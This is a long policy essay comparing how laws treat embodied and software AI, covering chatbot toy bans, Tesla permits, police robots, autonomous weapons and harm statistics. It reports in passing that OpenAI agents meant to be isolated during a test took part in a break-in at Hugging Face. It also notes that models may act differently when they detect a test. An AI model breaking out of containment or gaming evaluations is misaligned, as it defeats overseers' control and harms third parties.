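The invented examples below show how the rules differ. The revenue figures are annual.

| System | Training operations | Developer's revenue | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large general model | 3 × 10²⁶ | $20 billion | Frontier model, with all duties | Presumed systemic risk |
| Equally capable model with more efficient training | 6 × 10²⁵ | $20 billion | Not a frontier model | Presumed systemic risk |
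| Start-up's very large model | 2 × 10²⁶ | $50 million | Frontier model, but no duty to publish a safety framework | Presumed systemic risk |
| Smaller general model that is unusually good at hacking | 5 × 10²⁴ | $50 million | Not a frontier model | Systemic risk only if the Commission designates it |
| Credit-scoring model | 10¹⁵ | $20 billion | Not a frontier model | High-risk because of its use |

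California treats the two most capable models differently because one developer trained its model more efficiently. Anthropic's proposed threshold would fix that, but it still wouldn't cover the hacking model. A threshold low enough to cover the hacking model would also cover many harmless models.

Basing the rules on revenue has a different weakness. It spares small companies from having to hire compliance staff, but low revenue doesn't make a start-up's model safer. If the company lets anyone download the model, revenue may also be a very poor measure of how many people use it.

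The credit-scoring model can do only one thing, and it needs a hundred billion times less computing than frontier models comparable to the hacking model. It falls under the AI Act because someone could lose a home over an unfair score. A computing threshold low enough to cover it would also cover almost all software, so laws based on capability can't replace laws based on use.

Legislators expected their thresholds to become outdated. California's technology department has to recommend updates every year from 2027, and the European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or reach justify it, taking account of benchmark results and the number of users.

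Testing every model directly would track capability more closely, but a developer knows the result only after training, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss and not pass them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss reflects better algorithms as well as more computing, but it doesn't measure what a model learns later, during reinforcement learning, when developers reward it for things such as solving problems and writing code. A model could therefore become much more dangerous while its pretraining loss stayed the same.

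## Case comparisons that hold the software or the machine constant

A delivery drone and a credit score differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference explains their different rules. Closely matched cases leave fewer possible explanations. If legislators treat the same chatbot differently on a phone and in a teddy bear, its capability can't be the reason. Likewise, physical embodiment can't explain why they would treat two physically identical cars differently.

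### The same chatbot in an app and a teddy bear

On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about children and chatbots. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes SB 1119, the law for apps. It sets time limits for minors, requires built-in mental health resources, and makes operators alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. SB 867, the law for toys, bans anyone from making or selling a toy that includes a companion chatbot in California until January 2031.

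The toy ban uses the definition of a companion chatbot that California adopted for apps in 2025, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026). The ban defines a toy as a physical product for children under 16 to play with. A company can therefore offer a chatbot to a ten-year-old on a tablet, within limits, but can't sell the same child a stuffed rabbit that runs the same software.

New York made a similar distinction. In October 2026 it barred companies from offering children chatbots with certain features, such as those that foster emotional dependency. On 24 November Governor Kathy Hochul signed a five-year ban on AI chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Hughes (2026), in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*, notes that the ban takes effect after 90 days.

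Capability can't explain the difference, because the toys use much the same software as the apps. In a letter from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), US senators say AI toys are built on large language models, particularly OpenAI's. The news site Futurism points out that OpenAI's age restrictions on its own chatbot don't seem to apply to toymakers who build on its models.

Physical injury doesn't explain the ban on AI toys either. By February 2026, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency responsible for toys, had found no evidence that AI in toys had injured any child. The California State Assembly's case for the ban relied on a death linked to an app, although such apps remained legal. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot, and the Assembly argued that companies were now putting "this same technology"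 into toys.

The consumer group PIRG also tested AI toys themselves. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) found that some had disturbing conversations. PIRG's 2026 report found that some toys discussed sex, told children where they might find matches, and acted upset when a child had to leave. Their safety limits weakened the longer a child talked to them. Researchers have reported similar failures in chatbot apps, so these findings are a reason to regulate both the toys and the apps.

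The salience explanation fits better. In his office's press statement, *Sen. Gounardes' Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026), Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored New York's ban, compared the toys to Talky Tina, a sinister doll in a 1963 episode of *The Twilight Zone*. A talking doll that frightens parents is easy to picture, but the statement is weak evidence of why his colleagues voted for the bill.

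Differences in lobbying may matter more than physical form. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed AB 1064, the stricter bill on companion chatbot apps, warning that it might lead to "a total ban" on minors using these products (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*). Eleven months later he signed a total ban on chatbot toys. Legislators had already removed parts of AB 1064 that drew opposition, according to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blames a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign for the veto, though the group had sponsored the bill and had reason to be angry.

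The toy ban had much weaker opponents. The California Legislature's *SB 867 (Padilla)* lists only two, the Civil Justice Association of California and the California Retailers Association. *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, from Senator Padilla's office, reports that the bill passed the Senate unanimously and the Assembly by 74 votes to 1. OpenAI, meanwhile, supported the new limits on apps, which let it keep its younger users.

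The two products also differ in their usefulness and in the age of their users. Teenagers use chatbots for schoolwork, and Newsom argued that they need to learn about AI. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) made a similar argument for the toys, without success. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, business groups in New York objected that restrictions on chatbots for minors would cut children off from essential tools. Many AI toys are for children too young to read, which is a good reason for stricter rules. A chatbot app made for four-year-olds would be a better test of embodiment, because if legislators left it on sale while they banned the equivalent doll, age could not be the reason.

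Even in California, a body alone doesn't lead to a ban. A talking humanoid sold to adults for housework isn't a toy, so at most it would have to follow the rules for companion chatbots, if its software met that definition.

### The argument that a body helps AI escape regulation

*AI Is Moving Into Physical Products, And Out of Regulatory Reach* (Steinberg, September 2025) argues that embodiment has the opposite effect, and that AI escapes existing rules more easily as it becomes more physical. American law regulates products for physical safety, services for speech and data, and apps through the platforms that carry them. An AI toy is all three, but no single agency is responsible for everything it does. The product-safety agency checks for physical hazards such as sharp edges, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) punishes deception and breaches of children's data rules, but neither sets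 standards for how a doll should talk to a lonely child.

Five months later, the product-safety agency confirmed part of this argument in a speech to the toy industry. In *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, Feldman (2026) said that the agency was "not a content regulator" and had no authority over psychological harm. It could act against a toy whose battery burned a child but not against one that encouraged a child to play with matches. The inherited-law explanation predicts this, since Congress created the agency to prevent physical injuries.

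The state bans of autumn 2026 are strong evidence against the broader claim that regulators can't reach these products. Senator Padilla's office presented California's ban as an extension of toy-safety law, which already covered choking hazards and toxic substances. Older law can therefore support a new rule by analogy even when the relevant agency refuses to act. However, a Maryland bill to regulate AI toys died, according to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*.

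In 2017 Germany banned My Friend Cayla, a connected doll, as an illegal spying device under a telecommunications law that prohibits transmitters disguised as everyday objects. A phone app that recorded the same child would have escaped that law because a phone isn't disguised. The doll's shape triggered the rule, but legislators had written it for hidden microphones, long before there were AI toys.

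A physical product can also be easier to keep off the market. OpenAI suspended FoloToy, the maker of a talking bear called Kumma, within days of PIRG's 2025 report, according to NPR's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). Futurism later found FoloToy still claiming to offer an OpenAI model, although OpenAI said it had not restored the company's access. OpenAI may struggle to tell which toys use its software, but a shop can stop selling the bear.

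Steinberg's argument is more convincing for wearable devices, which the toy bans don't cover. An AI bracelet can record bystanders without their consent. Whether that is legal depends on the state, since only about a dozen require everyone in a conversation to consent.

### The same Tesla with and without a responsible driver

Tesla sells rides in the San Francisco Bay Area in cars with Level 2 driver assistance and a person supervising from the driver's seat. California's autonomous vehicle law applies only to Level 3 and above. Tesla therefore operates under the same type of permit as a limousine company, according to Pat Tsen, a state regulator quoted by Electrek.

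The permit affects how much the public can learn. Gizmodo's *California Regulator Says Tesla's Robotaxis Are More Like a Limo* reports that Tesla doesn't have to give the state the safety and driving data that Waymo and Zoox must provide. Electrek adds that Tesla has never published full data on how often people have to take over from its software.

In Texas, Tesla uses similar cars but accepts a different legal role. ArenaEV's *Tesla Robotaxis in Austin get a driver in a legal sidestep* describes how Tesla put human drivers in its Austin cars as a state law on driverless services approached. In May 2026 the company certified its Texas robotaxis as Level 4, which means they need no human driver within their operating area, while customers' cars remained at Level 2 (Singh, 2026, *Tesla Self-Certifies Level 4 Autonomous Vehicles in Texas*).

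Bodily harm can't explain the different rules, since both versions of the car would hit a pedestrian equally hard. A pedestrian might not be able to tell them apart without looking for a driver, so salience explains the rules only if an empty driver's seat itself alarms people.

Capability explains only part of the difference. The law depends on how far the car can drive without a person, but regulators largely rely on the company's own description of this. If Tesla halved its software's mistakes but kept a supervisor in every car, its California service would still be Level 2, while a competitor with worse software and no supervisor would need driverless permits.

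Stanford CIS (2021), a legal analysis of California's testing rules, described Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" as a system that functioned as driver assistance but that Tesla aspired to make an automated driving system. Under that reading, California could have applied the rules to Tesla because of what the company was developing, but it didn't. DSHR's Blog (2026) points out that in 2026 Tesla was still telling regulators that its cars were not autonomous while defending its right to call the service a "Robotaxi".

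Names can affect how closely people supervise a car. A California judge ruled in December 2025 that Tesla's marketing of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" broke the state's false-advertising laws. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla adopted the name "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe but kept "Full Self-Driving" in the United States.

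Human supervision can fail, which weakens the case for regulating driver assistance much more lightly than driverless operation. In *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, Lambert (2026) reports that a Tesla with driver assistance on crossed a highway median in New Jersey and killed a man. Federal crash reporting does cover driver assistance, and in August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash that involved Autopilot. Driver assistance is mostly subject to liability and reporting, while driverless operation in California also needs approval before use.

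Inherited law best explains that division. States have licensed human drivers for about a century, so a car with a responsible person at the wheel fits the old system even if software does most of the driving. Without that person, legislators have to write new rules.

Lorries fit this explanation too. In California, an ordinary lorry needs a licensed driver, whereas a driverless one needs a testing permit. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that the state issued its first such permits to Aurora and Kodiak in August 2026, even though the Teamsters union had sued days earlier to have the new rules repealed.

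### Facial recognition and armed robots in San Francisco

San Francisco's legislature, the Board of Supervisors, has restricted police use of both software and robots. In May 2019 the supervisors voted 8 to 1 to ban city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. Civil-liberties groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union had campaigned for the ban because they feared that the software would misidentify people, especially those with darker skin, and let the police track anyone who walked past a camera. The ban was so broad that the supervisors soon had to amend it to let city employees keep phones with face unlocking.

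On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's supervisors voted 8 to 3 for a policy that would have let the police use robots to kill people in extreme circumstances. After protests and worldwide news coverage, they reversed the decision on 6 December by the same margin. The robots were remote-controlled and used for jobs such as bomb disposal. The police had no plan to fit them with guns but wanted the option of attaching explosives, as Dallas police had done in 2016 to kill a gunman.

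The reversal is good evidence for the salience explanation. The robots were no more capable or dangerous on 6 December than they had been a week earlier, but far more people were thinking about them. However, the supervisors were deciding whether the police could kill by remote control, and someone could reasonably object to that without fearing robots in general.

The two cases don't show that the city treated robots more strictly. The software ban came more than three years earlier, when there was no well-known case of the technology harming anyone in San Francisco, and it covered ordinary investigations. The robot decision left the police free to use the same machines for anything except lethal force. Facial recognition also can't injure anyone directly, so if concern about bodily harm explained the two decisions, the city should have restricted robots first.

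Organised campaigns were important in both cases. The robots came to a public vote because a 2021 state law already required local approval of policies on military equipment, including police robots. If the police had adopted the policy privately, it might never have attracted enough attention to be reversed.

The software ban was easier to evade. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked other police forces to run facial-recognition searches for them at least five times since the ban. An officer can email a photograph to a colleague in another city, but sending a robot with explosives on another force's behalf would be much harder to hide.

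### Weapons that choose targets and software that recommends them

Armed forces can use AI in a weapon that finds and attacks a target by itself, or in software that recommends a target for a person to approve. The same explosive may kill the target in either case.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use, and all must allow appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The directive doesn't require the same review for software that only recommends targets, because a person still makes the decision.

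That person may have little time to consider the recommendation. Yuval Abraham (2024) reported in *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, Israeli software that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the Gaza war. His anonymous military sources said officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, although they knew that roughly one in ten identifications was wrong. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

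If those sources are right, there can be very little difference between deciding and recommending. Holbrook and colleagues' simulated drone war also suggests this, since people often abandoned a correct identification when a machine disagreed. But human approval still matters legally, because it leaves an identifiable person responsible for the attack.

Autonomy explains the different treatment better than embodiment does, although the directive also exempts autonomous cyber capabilities. A program that chose its own targets in a computer network would not need this review, even if its attack cut power to a city. Cyber operations are still subject to other approval procedures.

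International diplomacy on autonomous weapons, by contrast, weakens the salience explanation. Campaigners have warned about these weapons for more than a decade under the vivid name "killer robots". Governments began informal expert meetings at the United Nations in 2014 and formal ones in 2017. In December 2024, the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution supporting further talks. Yet by the end of 2025, there was still no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons. Public alarm had drawn a lot of attention but had not led to a binding rule that several major military powers were willing to accept. The laws of war already apply to an attack whether a person, a program or a robot selects the target.

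### How quickly governments responded to incidents

If governments react more quickly to harm from machines, they should act sooner after an incident involving a car than after one involving a chatbot. The table shows the number of days from the harm to the first binding action (an order that an authority can enforce against the company) and to a relevant new law.

| Incident | First binding action | Days | New law | Days |
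|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car kills a pedestrian in Tempe, 18 March 2018 | Arizona suspends Uber's testing, 26 March 2018 | 8 | Arizona statute on driverless cars, 2021 | About 3 years |
| Cruise robotaxi drags a pedestrian in San Francisco, 2 October 2023 | California suspends Cruise's driverless permits, 24 October 2023 | 22 | California's AB 1777, signed 27 September 2024 | 361 |
| ChatGPT leaks some users' data, 20 March 2023 | Italy restricts ChatGPT, 30 March 2023 | 10 | None specifically in response | – |
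| Sewell Setzer dies, 28 February 2024 | FTC orders companies to provide information, 11 September 2025 | 561 | New York's law on AI companions, signed 9 May 2025 | 436 |
| Adam Raine dies, 11 April 2025 | The same FTC orders | 153 | California's SB 243, signed 13 October 2025 | 185 |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | None yet from California's lawsuit of 16 November 2026 | 108 to 138 to the lawsuit | Proposals only | – |

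The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software in Uber's car in Tempe detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. The car's supervisor was looking at a phone. Uber stopped testing the next day, before Arizona's governor suspended the company's tests. Arizona's 2021 statute largely turned the state's existing rules into law, so even this widely publicized death didn't make the state much stricter.

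The Cruise case began when a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it didn't receive footage of the dragging until 13 October, 11 days before it suspended the permits. Cruise's lack of disclosure therefore caused part of the delay and part of the punishment. AB 1777, which lets the police issue notices to companies when driverless cars break traffic laws, was also a response to robotaxis getting in the way of fire engines, so the crash was at most one of its causes.

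Italy's data-protection authority acted about as quickly against ChatGPT as American states did against the cars. It cited the leak, the lack of age checks, and doubts about whether OpenAI had a legal basis for using people's data. OpenAI blocked Italian users and restored access about four weeks later, after making changes. Physical embodiment made no difference to the speed in this comparison. In all three fast cases, an authority already had the power to stop the activity, which strongly supports the inherited-law explanation.

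American regulators had no permit to suspend after the deaths linked to chatbots. The FTC first ordered companies to provide information, which doesn't stop them from offering their products. Pluribus News reports that New York became the first state to regulate companion chatbots. Operators had to comply from 5 November 2025 (Flack Broadcasting, *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*), 616 days after Sewell Setzer's death.

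Much of the delay came before most people knew that his death might be connected to a chatbot. His mother sued Character.AI, the chatbot's developer, on 22 October 2024, 237 days after he died. New York passed its law 199 days after that. People can see at once that a car has hit someone, but finding out what a chatbot told a child may mean searching months of private messages. A body can therefore speed up regulation by making the cause of harm easier to see, even if nobody especially fears the machine.

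The results also depend on the starting date. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes Juliana, a 13-year-old in Colorado who died within a year of starting to use chatbots. She died in November 2023, and counting from then would add 112 days to New York's delay. The short delay after Adam Raine's death is misleading because SB 243 can't have originated as a response to it. Legislators introduced the bill in January 2025, before he died. Governor Newsom's office (2025) lists it among the bills he signed that October. SB 1119, the law named after Adam Raine, followed 517 days after his death.

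Courts can act where regulators have no permit to suspend. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the Setzer family's claims against Character.AI to proceed and accepted that the app could count as a product for some of those claims. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) reports that similar lawsuits, including one over Google's Gemini, are growing in number and could set standards before Congress does.

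The break-in at Hugging Face caused no reported physical injury. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated during the cybersecurity test, but METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that hundreds of them had taken part in the attack. California claims that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

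California's lawsuit took at least 108 days, compared with 22 days to suspend Cruise's permits. A lawsuit also doesn't bind anyone until a court issues an order or the parties settle. But the state acted against software with no body, in a case with no injured victim. According to Hughes, Hochul has since said she will propose stricter standards for the most advanced models, including independent experts inside AI companies.

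The Cruise and Hugging Face cases differ in permit requirements as well as in the speed of the response. Cruise needed a permit to operate, which the Department of Motor Vehicles could suspend, but no permit governed OpenAI's internal evaluation. It would be fairer to compare the Hugging Face case with a serious robot failure inside a private laboratory, where no vehicle permit would apply either.

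### Votes against data centres

Software that has no body of its own still runs in data centres, which people can see. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states that would restrict construction. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

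A chatbot is equally capable whether it runs in a data centre next door or in another country, but the data centre's location changes its local effects. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026) reports that opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution. These objections could apply equally to a data centre that streamed films or stored bank records. They support the idea that physical things attract rules, though for reasons that have little to do with AI's risks.

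Opponents of data centres could use existing law, because local governments have long controlled what companies can build but have little power over how they train models. Some voters may have rejected a data centre because they were worried about AI taking their jobs and had no other ballot measure on AI. We can't distinguish those voters from people worried about their water supply using the results alone. It would help to compare these votes with votes on battery factories or other buildings that use similar amounts of electricity.

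The towns that voted on these measures also aren't a random sample of American towns, because campaigners are most likely to seek a vote where opposition is already strong. A town that blocks a data centre doesn't make the software safer, because the company may build elsewhere. If enough towns did the same, they could slow the growth of computing, but this would affect useful and dangerous models alike.

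### The cases side by side

| Comparison | Held fixed | What differs | What authorities did | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI toys and chatbot apps | Much the same software | Body, usual age of users, strength of the lobby | Banned the toys in two states and restricted the apps | Organised interest and salience |
| Supervised and driverless Teslas | Nearly the same car | Who is responsible for driving | California requires approval only for driverless operation | Inherited law, then capability |
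| San Francisco police technology | City and police force | Body, purpose, type of harm | Banned facial recognition, then only the lethal use of robots | Organised interest, with salience behind the robot reversal |
| Autonomous weapons and targeting software | Military purpose | Whether a person approves each target | The United States reviews the weapons specially; no specific treaty by the end of 2025 | Capability |
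| Responses to incidents | A widely reported harm | Body, visibility of the cause, existing powers | Acted within 22 days where an authority could already stop the activity | Inherited law |
| Data centres and the software they run | The AI model | Local physical effects | Voters restricted many of the buildings | Inherited law and organised interest |

These cases can rule out simple explanations, but they can't show how often each explanation is right. Most are famous because something surprising happened, such as a reversal within a week or a ban on talking teddy bears. Similar systems that regulators treated alike rarely make the news. Few of the pairs are perfectly matched. A teddy bear and an app differ in their users as well as in embodiment, and San Francisco's decisions came more than three years apart.

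The cases are also not independent. California appears in most of them, and Newsom signed or vetoed several of the bills. The same few deaths influenced both the app laws and the toy bans. The six comparisons therefore provide less evidence than six unrelated ones would.

A stronger study would choose its cases by a rule before anyone knew the outcomes. Researchers could take every AI bill introduced in the 50 states in a given year and record whether it covered a machine, who lobbied on it, what older law existed, and whether it passed. This would give failed bills, such as Maryland's toy bill, the same weight as successful ones, such as New York's.

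## Recorded harm compared with regulatory attention

Matched cases show how governments treated particular systems. To tell whether governments gave more attention to systems that caused more harm, we also need to count both harm and attention. Driverless cars are a good place to start because American companies have had to report their crashes since 2021.

### Crash rates of driverless cars

The best independent estimate comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American car insurers fund. Its study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024.

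Waymo had to report even slight scrapes, while people leave around half of their crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). A direct comparison would have been unfair to Waymo, so the researchers read the written account of each crash and kept only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 159 of 736 crashes across all companies, 64 of which involved a Waymo with no human driver.

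Sixty-four crashes over about 50 million miles is a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers on similar roads had 4.06 per million, which would be about 203 crashes over the same distance. Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers more miles.

| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | About 50 million, to the end of 2024 | 271.3 million, to June 2026 |
| Crashes a person would report | 68% fewer (60% to 75%) | Not among its main results |
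| Crashes with any injury | 81% fewer (68% to 89%) | 82% fewer (79% to 85%) |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | Too few to compare | 95% fewer (85% to 99%) |

Brackets show 95% confidence intervals. The Waymo intervals come from a standard calculation for rare events, which treats the human rate as exactly known. They are based on about 183 injury crashes and only three serious ones.

The two estimates for injury crashes agree closely, but they use very different crash rates for human drivers. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo raises the human rate to allow for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, Waymo's estimate of the overall reduction would be about 74%.

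Empty cars also affect the results. In 31 of the 64 crashes, nobody was inside the Waymo, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined the more serious crashes in federal reports from every operator. Someone was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. The share was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Putting fewer people in danger is a real benefit, but Teoh and colleagues warn that robotaxis could cancel it out by adding traffic.

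The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving driverless Waymos, but at human drivers' rate we would expect only about 1.1 over 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of none.

None of this applies to other companies. Cruise had 50 crashes that a person would have reported, but operators don't have to publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate its crash rate. NHTSA counted 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. Espeland (2026) presented this count in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, warning that the agency was making no safety claims. Crashes of cars and other light vehicles rose from 148 in 2022 to 495 in 2024 as companies drove more miles. These crashes include one in which a car touched a hanging chain in a car park and another in which a passenger opened a door into traffic.

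Crash counts also miss some of the trouble driverless cars cause, because a robotaxi can delay an ambulance without hitting anyone. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA told companies to fix a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

Ordinary cars do far more damage than robotaxis. NHTSA estimates that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, or about 100 a day, and its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* estimates another 7,770 deaths in the first quarter of 2026. A human-driven car is just as visible as a robotaxi, so novelty must account for much of the extra publicity that robotaxi crashes get.

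### Injuries from drones and factory robots

Recorded drone injuries are few and mostly minor. *Drone Injuries and Safety Recommendations* (Gorucu and Ampatzidis) found 89 cases in a sample of American emergency departments and estimated about 4,250 nationwide in the second half of the 2010s. The published confidence interval, 3,625 to 3,790, doesn't contain that estimate, so the data support only a rough figure of 4,000. Most patients had cuts, usually to the fingers, and 95% went home after treatment. The one person who died had used a metal pole to free a drone from a power line. *Recreational Drone-Related Injuries in Children* (Khan and Brown, 2021) found only 26 injured children in ten years of data from the same hospital sample, though more than half had injuries to the head or face.

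These counts can't be turned into a rate. Unmanned Airspace gives 453,635 registered commercial drones and 371,334 registered recreational flyers for November 2025, but not their flight hours.

Aviation authorities also have to consider rarer dangers, such as a collision with a crewed aircraft. In 2025, 20% of American crop-spraying operators reported unsafe encounters with drones, according to AVweb's *Ag Aircraft Drone Encounters Increased In 2025 Season*. The figure comes from the operators' trade association, when the industry was worried about losing right of way to drones. Some people also use drones as weapons. *Analyzing unmanned aerial vehicle (drone) attacks; a disaster medicine perspective* counts 173 attacks by non-government groups between 1970 and 2020, which killed 92 people. Registration can do little to prevent such attacks, since attackers are unlikely to register their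 drones.

Deaths caused by industrial robots in American workplaces have received little publicity. Larry Layne, a US government researcher, found 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017, or about 1.6 a year. Most involved stationary robots, and many victims were doing maintenance. A later analysis of employers' severe-injury reports found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. Finger amputations and fractures were among the common injuries.

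The timing of American rules for drones and factory robots favours the salience explanation. FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) records that the agency introduced drone registration in 2015 and Part 107 in 2016. Few drone injuries were known at the time. Factory robots had been killing workers for decades, yet the United States still has no workplace standard specific to them. But existing law could also explain the difference, because the FAA already controlled the airspace and employers already had general duties to guard machines.

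### Fraud and cyberattacks

Fraud accounts for the largest recorded financial losses involving AI software, although AI's share is uncertain. Victims reported almost $21 billion in losses to the FBI's internet crime centre for 2025, of which about $893 million came from complaints that mentioned AI. The $893 million probably leaves out some fraud that used AI, since victims may not know that software wrote a message or imitated a voice. It could also overstate the harm AI caused, because some of these criminals would have succeeded without AI.

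In early 2024, a single deepfake fraud cost the engineering firm Arup about $25 million. An employee in Hong Kong paid the criminals after a video call in which the other participants were realistic AI-generated imitations. The consulting firm Deloitte has projected that generative AI could raise American fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027. That number is a forecast, though news stories sometimes quote it beside the FBI's.

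There is no comparable total for cyberattacks. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The company estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. Its report shows what the software could do, but does not include an estimate of the damage in money.

### Three scandals, two of them without AI

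Some of the worst documented harm from software came from governments and a state-owned company. People often cite three cases as warnings about AI, but only the Dutch one involved machine learning.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority began using a self-learning model in 2013 to score benefit claims for the risk of error or fraud. Officials checked the claims with the highest scores. The model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials demanded that parents repay a whole year's benefits, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, for small mistakes. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model influenced who came under suspicion, but the harsh repayments came from officials' reading of the law and began years before the model was in use.

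Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used automated income averaging to identify supposed welfare overpayments. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits. The system divided the A$13,000 by 26 fortnights, treated the student as earning A$500 in each, and calculated that the student had been overpaid while unemployed. Using a method no more advanced than division, the government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

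The British Post Office's Horizon software, an ordinary accounting system made by Fujitsu, showed false shortfalls in branch accounts. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local branches based on its data. Some went to prison, and a public inquiry heard that at least 13 people may have killed themselves. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the defendants had little means of doing so.

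These cases are evidence against regulating software by its capability alone. Robodebt's software could do almost nothing, yet it harmed hundreds of thousands of people because a government acted on its results. The three systems also had no bodies, and the authorities took years to accept what victims were telling them.

### What experts say about severe risks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers risks that injury statistics can't capture. It groups them into malicious use, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons; malfunctions, including the loss of human control over AI; and effects on society, such as lost jobs. According to the report, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice develop biological weapons.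 The report also describes wide disagreement among experts about how likely a loss of control is.

The report covers only general-purpose AI and doesn't rank these risks by expected harm, so it doesn't show whether experts consider software more dangerous than drones or driverless cars.

Another survey has the same limitation. Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 about 11 worrying scenarios. Of the respondents, 86% were substantially or extremely concerned about the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, and 73% about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Respondents' median estimate of the chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or a similarly severe outcome was 5%. The scenarios did not include ordinary accidents with robots, perhaps because few people in the field would have ranked them near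 the top.

Industrial robots in the United States killed about 1.6 people a year in Layne's data. A software disaster that killed a million people would have the same expected toll if its yearly probability were about one in 630,000. Anyone who thinks such a disaster is more likely than that should consider it the larger risk, even if they think the survey's 5% is far too high.

The calculation compares one well-recorded kind of machine with one imagined disaster, and its result depends on a probability that nobody can estimate well. It doesn't rule out extreme harm from embodied systems. An attacker might take over a whole fleet of vehicles, and autonomous weapons could kill on a large scale.

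### Why the counts are hard to compare

Much of the difference between these records comes from who has to report. American companies must report crashes if a car was driving itself within 30 seconds of the impact. Drone operators flying under Part 107 must report certain safety events to the FAA. Developers of the largest models now have to report some incidents as well, but a lender whose software wrongly rejects applicants generally has no duty to tell anyone how often this happens.

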